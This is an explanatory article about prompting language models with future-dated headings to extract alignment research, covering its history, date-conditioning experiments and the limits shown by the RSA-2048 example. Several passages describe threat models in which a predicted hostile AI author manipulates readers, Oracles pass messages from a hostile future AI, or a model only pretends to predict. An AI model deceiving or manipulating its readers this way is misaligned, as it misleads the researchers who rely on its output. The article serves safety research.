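# Prompting language models for alignment research dated in the future

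## What is the proposal, and where did it come from?

Future-dated prompting is a proposed way to obtain research on AI alignment before anyone has done it. The user gives a language model the opening of a document that does not yet exist, such as the title page of a textbook dated 2067, and the model writes what would most probably follow. Supporters argue that if the model predicts well enough, the continuation will contain results that human researchers would otherwise need decades to reach.

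Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of it is everyday engineering, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions without helping someone build a weapon. The people who proposed future-dated prompts were worried about later systems that would be far more capable than any human expert and whose conduct nobody could check step by step. They feared that companies would build such systems before anyone knew how to align them. A method that produced the missing research early would let people learn how to align these systems before they were built. The proposers hoped to do this with a kind of AI that only predicts text and has no aims of its own.

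### How a prompt works on a model that predicts text

Developers begin building a language model by running it over an enormous quantity of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training process scores it on the token that actually came next. The score is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

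loss = −log P(next token | all the tokens before it)

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 bit for a token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits for a token to which it gave 1/8. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average loss. A model with only this training is called a base model. Most people only ever use post-trained models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions or complete tasks. InstructGPT was an early family of post-trained models. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* explains that the company derived it from its pretrained models with the help of human feedback.

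The whole proposal depends on the fact that a model minimizes its average log loss by giving the true probabilities. Suppose a phrase continues with one word 70 percent of the time and with another word 30 percent of the time. A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.88 bits. If it gives the more common word 90 percent, the average rises to 1.10 bits, because the loss is so large when the other word appears. If it gives each word 50 percent, the average is 1 bit. Log loss does not reward text for being true or useful. When a careless author makes a mistake, a model that assigned the mistake a high probability scores better than one that assigned a high probability to the correct answer.

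Ideally, such training produces a predictor, a model whose outputs are its best estimate of what text (or other data) would appear, given what it has seen so far. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares it to a system that predicts the next frame from a camera. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process by which people write things and post them online, and the text is scraped and filtered into a training set. To predict that text well, the model needs some representation of the world that produced it, including who is writing, what they know and what has happened recently. It is an assumption that real language models work this way. Hubinger and colleagues list other things such a model could be, from a loose collection of heuristics to an agent that only pretends to predict, and everything they propose depends on the model being a predictor.

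A user steers a predictor by conditioning, which means restricting it to the cases in which some given text or observation occurs. Prompting is the usual way to do it:

P(continuation | prompt) = P(prompt followed by continuation) / P(prompt)

On this view, a prompt narrows down which document this could be, rather than giving an instruction, and the model draws a continuation from the possibilities that remain. Arun Jose's 2022 post *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* imagines a prompt announcing an imminent asteroid strike and then introducing an excerpt from the last public broadcast before the impact. A strong enough predictor would have to allow for how society had changed by then and how long before the strike communications would go down, since both affect what a broadcaster would say. Later events can also be evidence about earlier ones. Hubinger and colleagues give the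 example that if we learn someone will dig up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can be fairly sure it was in the ground yesterday. Similarly, a heading dated 2067 has implications for everything that happens before then.

The user can condition the model only on what a document would show, not on the facts behind it. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of condition an observation conditional. In a prompt, the user can specify that a textbook announces a solution to the alignment problem, but not that the solution works.

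### What each part of the heading contributes

For a future-dated prompt, the quantity of interest is

P(text | title, author, source, date)

that is, the probability of each possible text, given that it stands under a certain title and comes from a certain author, outlet and time.

The title in the prompt sets the subject, but a title alone is a poor prompt because most documents that promise a solution to a famous open problem do not contain one. *ASoT thoughts on GPT-n*, a sceptical note, says that prompting a model with "A solution to the alignment problem:" will never work. Even if the model understood more physics than the smartest human, it would not report that understanding, because the human writers in its training data would be unlikely to have written it. Better prediction does not help, because if the most likely author under a given heading is mediocre, a better predictor imitates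 mediocre work more faithfully.

The obvious remedy is to name an author. In an exchange from the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, one participant objected that a phrase about a "brilliant solution" would only produce what an average internet user considers brilliant. Another suggested attributing the prompt to a winner of both the Turing Award and the Fields Medal who had had an incredible insight the night before. This changes the predicted author, the person or AI system that the model infers wrote the text it is continuing. The model's knowledge stays the same, and the prompt is an attempt at elicitation, or getting a model to use an ability it already has.

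Naming a source in the prompt works as a filter, because journals and research institutes publish only some of what people write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of documents with a given title are popular articles and 5 percent are technical reports. If a certain institute's name heads one in a thousand of the articles but half of the reports, adding that name to the prompt raises the chance of a technical report from 5 percent to about 96 percent. Hubinger and colleagues saw something like this in a small trial, where a title alone produced an evasive essay and adding the name of a research organisation produced what at least looked like a real attempt.

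The date is the odd one out. Titles, authors and outlets all occur in the training data often enough for a model to learn what goes with what. Genuine documents from after the training cutoff, the date after which the data contains nothing, do not occur at all. The date therefore asks the model to extend a pattern beyond its last example: alignment papers from 2020 drew on ideas that nobody had in 2010, and papers from 2067 should draw on ideas that nobody has now. One can write this as a sum over histories:

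P(text | heading) = Σ P(history | heading) × P(text | history, heading)

Different histories could produce a document with this heading. In one, researchers make steady progress for forty years and someone writes up the results. In another, a humorist types the heading this afternoon. The user receives a sample from the mixture of these histories, and the hope behind the proposal is that most of the probability is on those in which researchers honestly did the work.

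### From an Oracle contest to the Alignment Forum of 2050

The idea goes back at least to a contest in the summer of 2019 about a different kind of AI. In *Contest*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an "Oracle", an AI confined to answering questions. Even an Oracle can do harm, since its answers influence the people who read them. One of the contest's two designs, the counterfactual Oracle, was meant to remove the incentive to manipulate readers. It is scored only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so it gains nothing from a manipulative answer.

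Wei Dai, a regular writer on the same forums, proposed asking this Oracle to predict the best posts that would appear during some future period on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers in the field publish and discuss their work. If an erasure occurred, people would wait for the period to pass, then use a machine-learning model to measure how closely the predictions resembled the posts that readers had voted to the top. Wei Dai thought this could speed up safety research considerably while remaining safe, because it would show researchers only posts similar to what they would have written themselves. He then generalised the idea, under the title "Plagiarize the future", to articles in any future newspaper, journal or blog.

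Wei Dai's Oracle proposal contained the central idea two years before the textbook prompt that people usually quote. The language model version differs in an important way. The Oracle's predictions are eventually corrected against the real posts, while a base model learns only from old text. If it writes a textbook dated 2067, nobody can、check it against the real one in time to be of use.

In the same thread, Chris Leong asked what would happen if another AI had written some of the predicted posts to manipulate their readers, and Wei Dai suggested predicting a private forum inside a research team instead. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (June 2020), Armstrong awarded Wei Dai $350 for the best question to a counterfactual Oracle. He wrote that the best suggestions had the Oracle report what humans would have achieved "had they done the work". He awarded another $150 to the contributor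 cousin_it, who had noticed that Oracles with overlapping time ranges could pass messages back in time from a hostile future AI.

*Contest* drew a follow-up in July 2020, weeks after OpenAI had introduced GPT-3. Its author moved Wei Dai's question from the Oracle to "GPT-N", the forum's name for a much stronger successor, and asked which specific dangers would arise if it wrote an Alignment Forum post. The sample prompt opened a series in which staff of two research organisations would explain how to audit the reasoning of complex models. The author reasoned that if GPT-N could write as well as a team of human experts, this would amount to automating alignment research at a high level. The prompt had no future date, and the quality was supposed to come entirely from attributing the series to those staff. Another plan from the GPT-3 period used a future model in a more ordinary way, to write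 plain descriptions of the parts of another neural network, and didn't involve dates either.

The textbook idea has a separate origin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that alignment is not impossible in principle. His usual metaphor is a textbook from one hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that actually work. He wrote that with it we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but his point was that we don't have it. He had in mind ideas like the replacement for the sigmoid, an activation function that most neural networks used for decades. The sigmoid is fragile and passes training signals badly through many layers. Its replacement, max(x, 0), is extremely simple and works much better. An idea like that takes a long time to find but only one line to write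 down, which is why a document alone could be so useful.

Someone had already proposed getting such a textbook from a language model. In November 2021, a commenter on a published debate between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo about the difficulty of alignment wrote that the case for certain doom from "GPT-6", then only a label for a much more powerful model, was still unconvincing. The commenter granted that some prompts would plainly be dangerous, such as one that asks for the output of a superintelligence, but offered a different one: "Advanced AI Alignment, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, release date: March 2067, Chapter 1:". The commenter argued that the model would return its estimate of a future safety textbook, which would be extremely valuable and unlikely to contain anything directly world-destroying. The comment predates *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky's "usually" suggests that the metaphor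 was in circulation before he wrote it there, but it is unclear whether the commenter had heard it.

The prompt is rather demanding, since its heading implies that Yudkowsky, born in 1979, is still writing textbooks at 87, that publishers still exist, and that alignment is studied at an advanced level. One person who replied had tried the idea on GPT-J, a small open model, and got an index with some chapter names. The same person thought that a stronger model might just as easily produce the rest of the forum comment, a joke book, or the real book with the subtle mistakes Yudkowsky might make. Worse, it might produce what an AI that had taken over by 2067 would publish under his name. Another objection was that if a model could write such a book, less careful people would soon have a similar model and would try the dangerous prompts. The defence was that a small team could work with the model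 in secret and without internet access, generate many versions of the book, and have safety researchers check them, since verifying a solution is generally easier than finding one.

In 2022 the idea moved from comment threads to detailed posts, mostly in the circle of Evan Hubinger, who later published the 2023 paper from Anthropic. Adam Jermyn wrote the most elaborate prompt in answer to a question from Hubinger about detecting deception. He assumed a model that could be conditioned on any observation and would stay accurate however strange the observation was. His prompt describes an alternative history in which, in the year 2000, humanity bans research into more capable machine learning, restricts chips with more than 10,000 transistors, and starts spending 2 percent of its income on alignment. These policies hold for two thousand years, and in the year 4000 researchers produce a textbook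 with proofs that its methods work. Others spend another century checking it by machine and by hand. The prompt ends by asking for the textbook's contents.

The 2067 prompt does not specify what happens before 2067, so the model fills in whatever history is most probable, which may include hostile AI. Jermyn's prompt differs in length and also rules out the histories he wants to avoid. However, its own history begins with an event that did not happen, so the model must predict a world that conflicts with what it has learned. Jermyn also recognized that if two thousand years were still too few, the most likely world fitting the description might be one where people were confused, or where someone had built a powerful AI after all.

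Jose's post came out of a training programme for alignment researchers, where Hubinger was his mentor. He credits the strategy to Janus, a pseudonymous writer known for describing language models as simulators. This need not conflict with Wei Dai having come first, because Wei Dai's idea was to ask an Oracle for future posts, while Janus and Jose were concerned with what a text predictor is and how one might extract an alignment researcher from it. Jose's example at the limit of capability is a simulated world that contains a superhuman alignment researcher, with no date specified.

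Jermyn then joined Hubinger and three others for the 2023 paper, which is still the longest treatment of the subject. Their version is the simplest. They propose conditioning the model on "what will be on the Alignment Forum in 2050". The model would have to infer a plausible course of events up to that year and show what researchers would most likely have written by then, which would let people "pull forward insights from the future". This is nearly the same as Wei Dai's entry, but without the Oracle and with the period moved thirty years out. By this time the enthusiasm had cooled somewhat. Hubinger and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether to predict the future or a counterfactual present in which the research is further along, but they insist that the predicted author should be human.

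### Three claims

All these versions depend on the same three claims: that a later date leads the model to produce better work, that the method does not require agency, and that a model can predict research without anyone doing it first.

The claim about the date is the most modest and the easiest to test. It requires the model to treat "2050" as evidence of how much was known when the text was written. A model that treated the date as a sign of science fiction could continue the prompt just as well without producing anything useful.

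Training AI systems to do alignment research is one of the three pillars of OpenAI's stated approach, and the simplest way to use such a system is to give it the problem and let it work. Future-dated prompting is meant to get the same research from a system without agency, meaning one that does not choose its outputs for their effects on the world in order to reach a goal. This made the idea attractive to people who fear AI systems with goals. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* contains the standard illustration. An optimiser asked for a great many paperclips may look for the most effective way to make them, however destructive. A predictor conditioned on a great many paperclips describes a person buying them at a shop, because it ranks outcomes by how likely they are and not by how well they serve a goal.

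Hubinger and colleagues also want to use predictors to obtain the results of long serial research, in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra workers can't simply divide it up. Jermyn's textbook rests on two thousand years of such research, but the model has no access to those years and writes its chapters in minutes. Either there is some way to reach the conclusions without doing the work, or the model has to do much of the work itself while it predicts. The second possibility would also be a problem for the claim about agency. One reply in 2021 argued that a model has to reproduce a great deal of thinking to write what Yudkowsky would write in 2067, and that training may more easily produce a general, goal-directed reasoner that happens to write the right text than a faithful model of one man.

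## Why would a later date draw out better research?

A predictor imitates the likely author of a document, even if that author is mediocre, so it may be capable of much better work than it produces. To get its best work, a user needs to give it a heading that good work is likely to follow.

A respected author or institute in the heading helps, but only up to the level of the best people working today. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model might be able to do some task better than any living person, and that a user who asks only for present-day documents would never see this ability, since nobody alive could plausibly have written the result. Suppose a model could work out a correct method for training superhuman systems to be honest. That method is a very improbable continuation of a report dated 2026, because no laboratory has it, but it might be quite probable in a real report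 from 2050, whose author could have known it. This assumes that the model has the ability.

### The davinci tests

Hubinger and colleagues ran their small trial of an institute's name on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always chose the most probable next token. The first prompt was just the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model replied that there was unfortunately no single solution, called the problem "complex and multifaceted", and suggested starting with the goals of the AI system. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that the model predicted a paper with this title would not contain a solution. They thought this prediction was right, at least for papers written at the time.

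The second test added "ARC Technical Report:" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. This time the model wrote that the report "presents a full solution" and would include a survey of the problem, a comprehensive approach made up of principles and strategies, and a discussion of the implications. The text contained no idea about alignment that a reader could use, and adding the institute's name mainly made the prose more confident. The researchers recognized that they had obtained a prediction of an article that claims to solve alignment, and they did not know whether it was the model's best attempt.

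The tests are also weak evidence because they used only one sample per prompt, although the authors kept the first text they got each time rather than picking flattering ones. And text-davinci-003 was a post-trained model, which may produce better text simply because someone has asked for it. The authors also tried some of the prompts on davinci, the base model, but at temperature zero it tended to repeat itself and recite memorised passages.

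An earlier version of the second example tested a future date where the published one has "ARC Technical Report". Hubinger and colleagues removed the date after further experiments convinced them that the effect "wasn't clearly real". The published tests therefore show that a source changed what the model wrote, but not that a date would.

### What a date is worth

Some arithmetic explains how a date could fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an undated alignment paper contains a real advance 2 percent of the time, and that a genuine paper from 2035 contains one 20 percent of the time. A user writes "2035" in the heading. The model can't be sure that the date is genuine. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the date being false, and assume for now that a falsely dated paper is about as good as an undated one. Then

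P(real advance) = q × 2% + (1 − q) × 20%

The result is 3.8 percent if q is 90 percent and 18.2 percent if q is 10 percent. The heading and the model's abilities are the same in both cases, but a reader has to go through about 26 papers to find one advance in the first case and five or six in the second. Nearly all the benefit of the date depends on whether the model puts most of its probability on what a real author in 2035 would write.

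The 3.8 percent is probably too high, because people who put future dates on documents are mostly writing fiction or jokes. If falsely dated papers never contain an advance, the first term is zero, and a model with q at 90 percent gives exactly 2 percent, the same as with no date. With a higher q, the date makes the result worse. So a later date is not always better. A genuine textbook from 2067 should contain more than a genuine paper from 2035, but q may well be higher for the textbook.

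### Do models believe future dates?

One can argue this either way from first principles. A base model's training data contains plenty of text with dates after the training cutoff, and all of it is speculation, fiction or error. A model that learned only these frequencies would put q close to 100 percent. However, the training data also comes from many years, which is some evidence that people will go on collecting text. Hubinger and colleagues add that developers might well train a model on text up to 2021 and then train it further on text from 2022, and that a model must be somewhat uncertain about when the collecting stopped. The answer depends on what the model has learned to predict. A model that has learned to predict whatever the collection process would ever pick up could predict real documents from 2050, but if it has learned a strict end date, it may be very hard for any heading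 to override that.

In 2023, the evidence suggested that language models did not treat future dates as real. GPT-3.5 seemed to write as if it were living at the time, and used "today" for the present even when the instructions set the text in a later year. Hubinger and colleagues also showed newspaper excerpts to text-davinci-002, a slightly older model, and asked whether they were authentic. The model often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 but accepted the same excerpt with an earlier date, even when nothing else in it indicated the year.

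But GPT-3.5's judgments were inconsistent. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again when the date was changed to 2100. It also accepted a report of the Democrats' success in the midterm elections dated to odd-numbered years, which have no midterms, and a report of snowy weather in New York dated to July. These errors suggest that dates had little effect on its answers, so its rejection of the 2050 article is weak evidence of how it treats future dates in general. The researchers say only that they "weakly believe" GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction.

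Much newer models still have trouble recognizing real news from after their training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, showed four recent models genuine news passages of this kind, told them the current date, and asked whether each passage was fabricated. The models judged 46 percent of the passages fabricated, with rates ranging from 20 percent for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The whole 46 percent can't be attributed to the date, because the study had no older articles for comparison and asking about fabrication may itself make a model suspicious. Still, these were ordinary news reports with the correct date supplied, and a model would need to be much more trusting to accept a textbook from 2067.

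A model can also accept a date in what it states but ignore it in how it writes. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses verb tense to measure the year a model implicitly writes from. For prompts such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2030 there", it checks whether the next word is more likely to be in the past tense ("was") or in the present or future ("is", "will"). The implicit year is the one at which the more likely tense switches from past to present or future. In 13 base models, it fell within about ten months, on average, of the end of the training data.

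The researchers then tried to shift the year implied by the model's verbs by stating a different current year in the prompt. They used 351 target years between 1900 and 2250 and a small open model that they had trained to expect such a statement. When asked what year it was, the model gave the stated year 94.6 percent of the time. The year implied by its verbs matched in only 1.7 percent of cases and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Larger models did somewhat better. One with 27 billion parameters matched just over half of the target years, but none of the others reached 40 percent. Verb tense is a narrow test, and a sentence stating the current year differs from a book's title page. But the result fits what Hubinger and colleagues had noticed about the word "today", and it suggests that a model could write dates and references to fit a 2050 heading while still treating the end of its training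 data as the present.

Imitating text from the past is easier than imitating text from 2050, because models have been trained on real documents from the past and their answers can be compared with them. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that leading models write convincingly as people of an earlier period when a prompt simply tells them to. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark of 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, each with a frame that gives a date and usually a kind of source. One question is about the fate of the soul after death, and the answer has to be one that could have appeared in *The Theosophical Forum* in 1903. No model was fully persuasive, though there was clear progress. Reasoning models could usually recognize their own weak answers when shown them next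 to better ones. They had some grasp of how the period sounded but still didn't write that way, and a good prompt would need to close that gap.

A future setting seemed to work very well in one experiment. In 2023, Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, asked GPT-4 about events of 2022, which came after its training data ended. Asked directly, it did badly on the Academy Awards and refused to forecast inflation or unemployment. When asked for scenes set in the future in which characters mention the results as known facts, it named Will Smith as best actor every time and Jessica Chastain as best actress 42 percent of the time, although it missed best picture. The refusals suggest that the stories may have helped because they got around a trained reluctance to make predictions, not because they were set in the future.

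A later test supports this. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, together with news summaries. One prompt asked directly for a probability, and the other asked for a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the question on the day the answer became known. Lu scored the answers by their average squared error, where lower is better and a constant guess of 50 percent scores 0.25. Most models did worse with the script. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 when asked directly and 0.199 with the script, and GPT-4.1 went from 0.154 to 0.184. Qwen3-235B did slightly better with the script.

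Lu also had to specify in the prompt that the forecasters were never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote a scene in which the two looked back with regret on a failed prediction. Such a scene is likely in a story but useless as a forecast. Both experiments used post-trained models and openly asked for fiction, so they are only indirect evidence about a forged title page. But they do show that setting a text in the future is not enough to make a model reason better about it.

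### Making the date count

Any author can type a false date at the top of a story. To make dates more trustworthy, Hubinger and colleagues propose that developers tag every training document with its date and web address. Whoever collected the document would add the tag, and the model would learn in training that tags are reliable. A tag for an Alignment Forum post from 2050 should then influence the model more than the same words in a title. The commenter who came up with the 2067 textbook suggested something similar in 2021, with a word count included so that a short blog post would not fit the tag of a published book.

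Hubinger and colleagues would place the tags at random points in each document. As a side effect, a user could stop a continuation halfway, insert the opening of a tag, and let the model fill in the date and address, which would give a fairly direct reading of q.

Source tags do work, at least in small models. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web address in front of each document for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the rest. The finished model got 60.9 percent of common-sense questions right with the address of a trivia site in the prompt, 53.6 percent with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 54.7 percent with no address. Addresses that the researchers made up to suit each test raised the model's average over ten tests from 56.7 to 57.2, but did almost nothing for a model with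 ordinary training (55.7 to 55.8). So a user can't get the effect by typing a web address into the prompt of a model that was trained without the tags.

A future date is harder for a model to interpret than an unfamiliar source. When Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, they found that tags work mainly by grouping documents from the same source, and no training document belongs to the group "2050". It is somewhat encouraging that made-up addresses worked, since the model had never seen those either, but a made-up quiz site resembles real quiz sites. The tags most like 2050 are those from the last years before the training cutoff, so a model could reasonably respond with a paper from one of those years.

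The model might also give some probability to a document being mislabelled. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit to honest tags in training and to make this commitment obvious to the model. They think a false tag in a prompt should do no harm as long as no false tags get into the training data. Tagging all the training data may also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that models trained with tags were worse than models trained without them at working out the hidden context of a short prompt, but did as well on longer prompts. This matters less to someone who always supplies a tag than to a company whose customers mostly don't.

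Another proposal is to train the model on text in chronological order. Developers normally mix documents from all years. With documents in date order, the model would always be predicting text later than anything it had seen, so a question about the future would look just like its training. Hubinger and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that this wouldn't prepare the model well for a jump of 25 years. If the data arrived continuously, the model would only practise predicting a very short step ahead, and if there were large gaps, it would practise longer steps but with only a handful of examples.

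The experiments so far are not encouraging about long jumps in date. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark for training models month by month on web text, shows that models do clearly worse on months they haven't yet been trained on than on months they have. This is unsurprising, since nobody can foresee the news, and it doesn't mean that the models took the later text for fiction. More awkwardly, van Adrichem and colleagues found that in two models whose developers had trained them in two stages, the implicit current year stayed roughly constant within each stage and moved forward about two years when training switched to the second, more recent batch of data. A model's assumed current year seems to follow its training data, so time-ordered training would keep it up to date, but there is no sign that it would let the model write from a year beyond the last batch.

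The researchers also trained a model on examples in which they had moved all the years forward. The implicit year was 2040 for a target of 2041 and 2050 for a target of 2058, but only 2022 for a target of 2223. Training can evidently shift the year a model treats as the present by a few decades, which is further than prompting alone shifted it. However, the model may have learned to write "is" after "In 2040 there" without learning anything about 2040.

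The remaining proposal, which needs no new training, is to add evidence to the prompt that the document is real. Hubinger and colleagues observe that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would make a great title for an April Fools' post, and suggest ruling this out with further observations. The prompt could show the book online on several different days, none of them April 1, along with technical reviews, reports from reliable newspapers, and cryptographically signed statements from researchers who agree that the solution is valid.

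In the earlier example, a model with q at 90 percent gives odds of 1 to 9 that the date is genuine. Suppose endorsements are five times as common on genuine papers as on falsely dated ones. Adding them changes the odds to 5 to 9 and raises the chance of a real advance from 3.8 to about 8.4 percent. With a few more pieces of evidence like this, the model would treat the date as probably genuine. But this calculation leaves out the possibility that someone wrote the prompt to extract future research. Such a person would include endorsements at least as readily as a real publisher, so endorsements don't help rule that possibility out. The more perfect the evidence, the more it looks like such a person wrote it. The model may then write more prompt text, because that is what people who write long prompts tend to write next.

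It would be difficult to hide this from a capable model, because some things are much easier to check than to make. For example, anyone can verify the signature on a signed statement, but only the signer can produce it. A user could leave out whatever is impossible to fake, but a prompt that lacks exactly those things is suspicious too. Having another AI system write the reviews and news reports is no longer promising either. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 95.2 percent of the news articles and op-eds that a specialised detector had labelled AI-written, and only 1.8 percent of those the detector had labelled human. Frontier models' verdicts stayed the same when the researchers changed every year in a set of documents to 2026, so the models are probably judging by the prose itself.

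Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep a strong model from recognising that a document is a prompt. They put more hope in a model that recognises the prompt and still answers with what would follow if the document were real. They consider this quite plausible, and expect companies to work on it anyway, because a model that only extends its prompts is no use to customers. If it succeeds, much of the elaborate evidence becomes unnecessary, because the model would only have to suppose that the date is real rather than believe it.

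### Asking for more than the model can do

Even if one of these methods works and the model accepts whatever date the user gives it, Hubinger and colleagues advise against choosing 2100 and asking for the complete solution. A heading can only bring out ability that the model already has. If the model's best work is at the level of a good researcher in 2035, a heading from 2100 will still get work at that level. A more impressive document is also less likely to have been written by a human, so the model gives more probability to an AI author, which might be hostile.

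Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the quality of the output rises as the user moves the heading from 2028 to 2031 to 2035, then stays level up to 2050. Suppose also that the model's probability of an AI author is 5 percent at 2028, 10 percent at 2031, 20 percent at 2035 and 60 percent at 2050. The user should stop at 2035, because moving on to 2050 triples the risk of an AI author without improving the output.

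The authors call this stopping point the capability elicitation frontier. At the frontier, the user asks for exactly as much as the model can deliver, so the frontier moves outward as models improve. By this standard, their own test prompt, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", is a bad one to use in earnest until a model can write such a solution. They concede that overambitious prompts will often bring out a model's best work, but argue that a less ambitious prompt could get the same work at lower risk.

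To find the frontier, they suggest listing possible headings from most to least plausible, trying them in that order, and stopping once the results no longer improve. This is sensible advice, but someone has to judge whether one piece of unfamiliar research is better than another, and that becomes harder as the research becomes more valuable. It also works best if quality rises smoothly and then levels off. The model that rejected an article dated 2050 but accepted it when dated 2100 gives some reason to doubt that it will. With a model like that, a user who stopped at the first disappointing date might just have hit a year that the model rejects.

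## Must a predictor do the research in order to predict it?

A heading can only bring out what the model is able to produce, so the proposal needs a model that can produce research nobody has done. Critics can object that this requirement hides nearly all of the difficulty. The objection is a short argument:

1. Useful research from the future contains results that nobody has now.
2. A text that states such a result correctly and supports it must come from a process that found the result.
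3. When a user prompts a model, the model is the only process available.
4. So the model must do the research itself.

If this is right, a model given a future-dated prompt has to do decades of research in the time it takes to write the text, and if it can't, the text will be wrong or empty.

### How well the premises hold up

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, considered prompting a GPT model for one of his own posts from 2050. He conceded that he might become an old researcher who repeats himself for decades, in which case the model could easily predict the post but nobody would need it. The prompt is worth using only if the post contains something people have not yet worked out, and to predict that, the model has to go well beyond the text it was trained on.

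But some new results are much closer to published work than others. Two research groups may each have published half of an idea without reading the other's work. A model trained on both papers could combine the halves, and a reader would rightly call the result new. An unlikely document also doesn't always require much ability to produce. johnswentworth treated the improbability of the requested world as a measure of how far the model must generalize, and one of his readers objected with a weather example. A prompt that lists rain on 14 August, sun on the 15th, rain on the 16th and so on for a whole summer describes an extremely unlikely sequence, but a model can easily continue it. The objection matters most for results that don't follow from anything in print.

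Luck is an exception to the claim that a correct text must come from a process that found the result. If a question has two possible answers, a random guess is right half the time. Even a very good idea can be short enough to guess. Yudkowsky's example was max(x, 0), which a program that printed random short formulas would print fairly soon. The program wouldn't show which formula to keep, so whoever tested them all would have found it. A language model and its users can share the work in the same way. If the model gives the right idea a probability of 1 in 1,000, the users need about a thousand samples and a reliable test. Luck doesn't help with a long proof, because too many steps have to be right at once.

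A process can also find a result by a different route from the one that nature or people took. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape directly from its sequence of building blocks, without simulating the folding. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to reach the conclusions of forty years of research in less time. But AlphaFold learned from many thousands of shapes that laboratories had already measured, and nobody has thousands of solved alignment problems to train on.

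Processes outside the model can also contribute to the research. The people who wrote the training data did part of the work, a user who picks the best of fifty outputs does some more, and some post-trained models can run programs. The premise that the model is the only process available fits best in the most ambitious version of the proposal, where a base model with no tools gets a single request for a result that no training document contains. In that case, apart from luck, the result has to come from computation inside the model.

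### The factors of RSA-2048

A model can predict almost everything about a paper and still not have its result. For example, a future paper might report the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from an old public challenge. Nobody has published these factors. A computer can multiply two primes in an instant, but recovering them from a product this large takes an enormous amount of work with every known method for ordinary computers. Much of internet security relies on this difficulty.

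Suppose a user gives a predictor the title "The Prime Factors of RSA-2048" and a date in 2060. The model could reasonably give a probability close to 1 that such a paper prints the factors, since somebody may well have a large quantum computer by then, and few people would use that title without having the factors. It could also write a good history of the problem, a plausible description of the machine and the acknowledgements. But it would then have to print a prime factor, which has 309 digits. There are more than 10^304 primes of the right size, and knowing what papers look like doesn't help the model choose among them. Unless it can factor RSA-2048, its chance of printing the right digits is less than 1 in 10^304.

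Anyone who looked at the model's probabilities would see the problem, because at most positions each of the ten digits would have about a one-in-ten chance. But sampling picks a single digit at each position, so the finished paper contains a specific pair of numbers that looks just like a real pair until somebody multiplies them.

RSA-2048 is still unfactored. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the question, listed it as unbroken on 1 December 2026. *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing claims that someone had cracked it, but there was no public evidence that anyone had. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but *FT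 Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048 Used in Online Finance* (bloomingbit, 2026) had already summarized a Financial Times report that this research had not broken RSA-2048.

The largest challenge number that anyone has factored, RSA-896, has 270 digits. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, prints its two factors, which he found in September with Anthropic's model Claude. They end in 919 and 489, whose product, 449,391, ends in the same three digits as RSA-896. A computer can check the full multiplication in a moment. According to *Is RSA broken?*, finding the factors took about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year), and RSA-2048 would take roughly 35 billion times as much computation by the same method. In 2025, a model could have written a page with the same title and layout as Weis's and two 135-digit numbers, but the numbers would have been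 wrong.

Few research results are quite like this. A conclusion about alignment is much more closely related to the rest of its paper than 309 patternless digits are, so a model that understands the subject may get part of it right. But a wrong conclusion is also harder to notice, because it can't be checked with a single multiplication.

### When prediction is harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023) also uses factoring as an example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, where he imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Making the list is easy, because its writer can choose the primes first and then multiply them. A model that reads the list from left to right sees the product first, and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Similarly, he argues, a scientist writing a results section only has to report what happened in the laboratory, but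 a model predicting that section has to foresee it.

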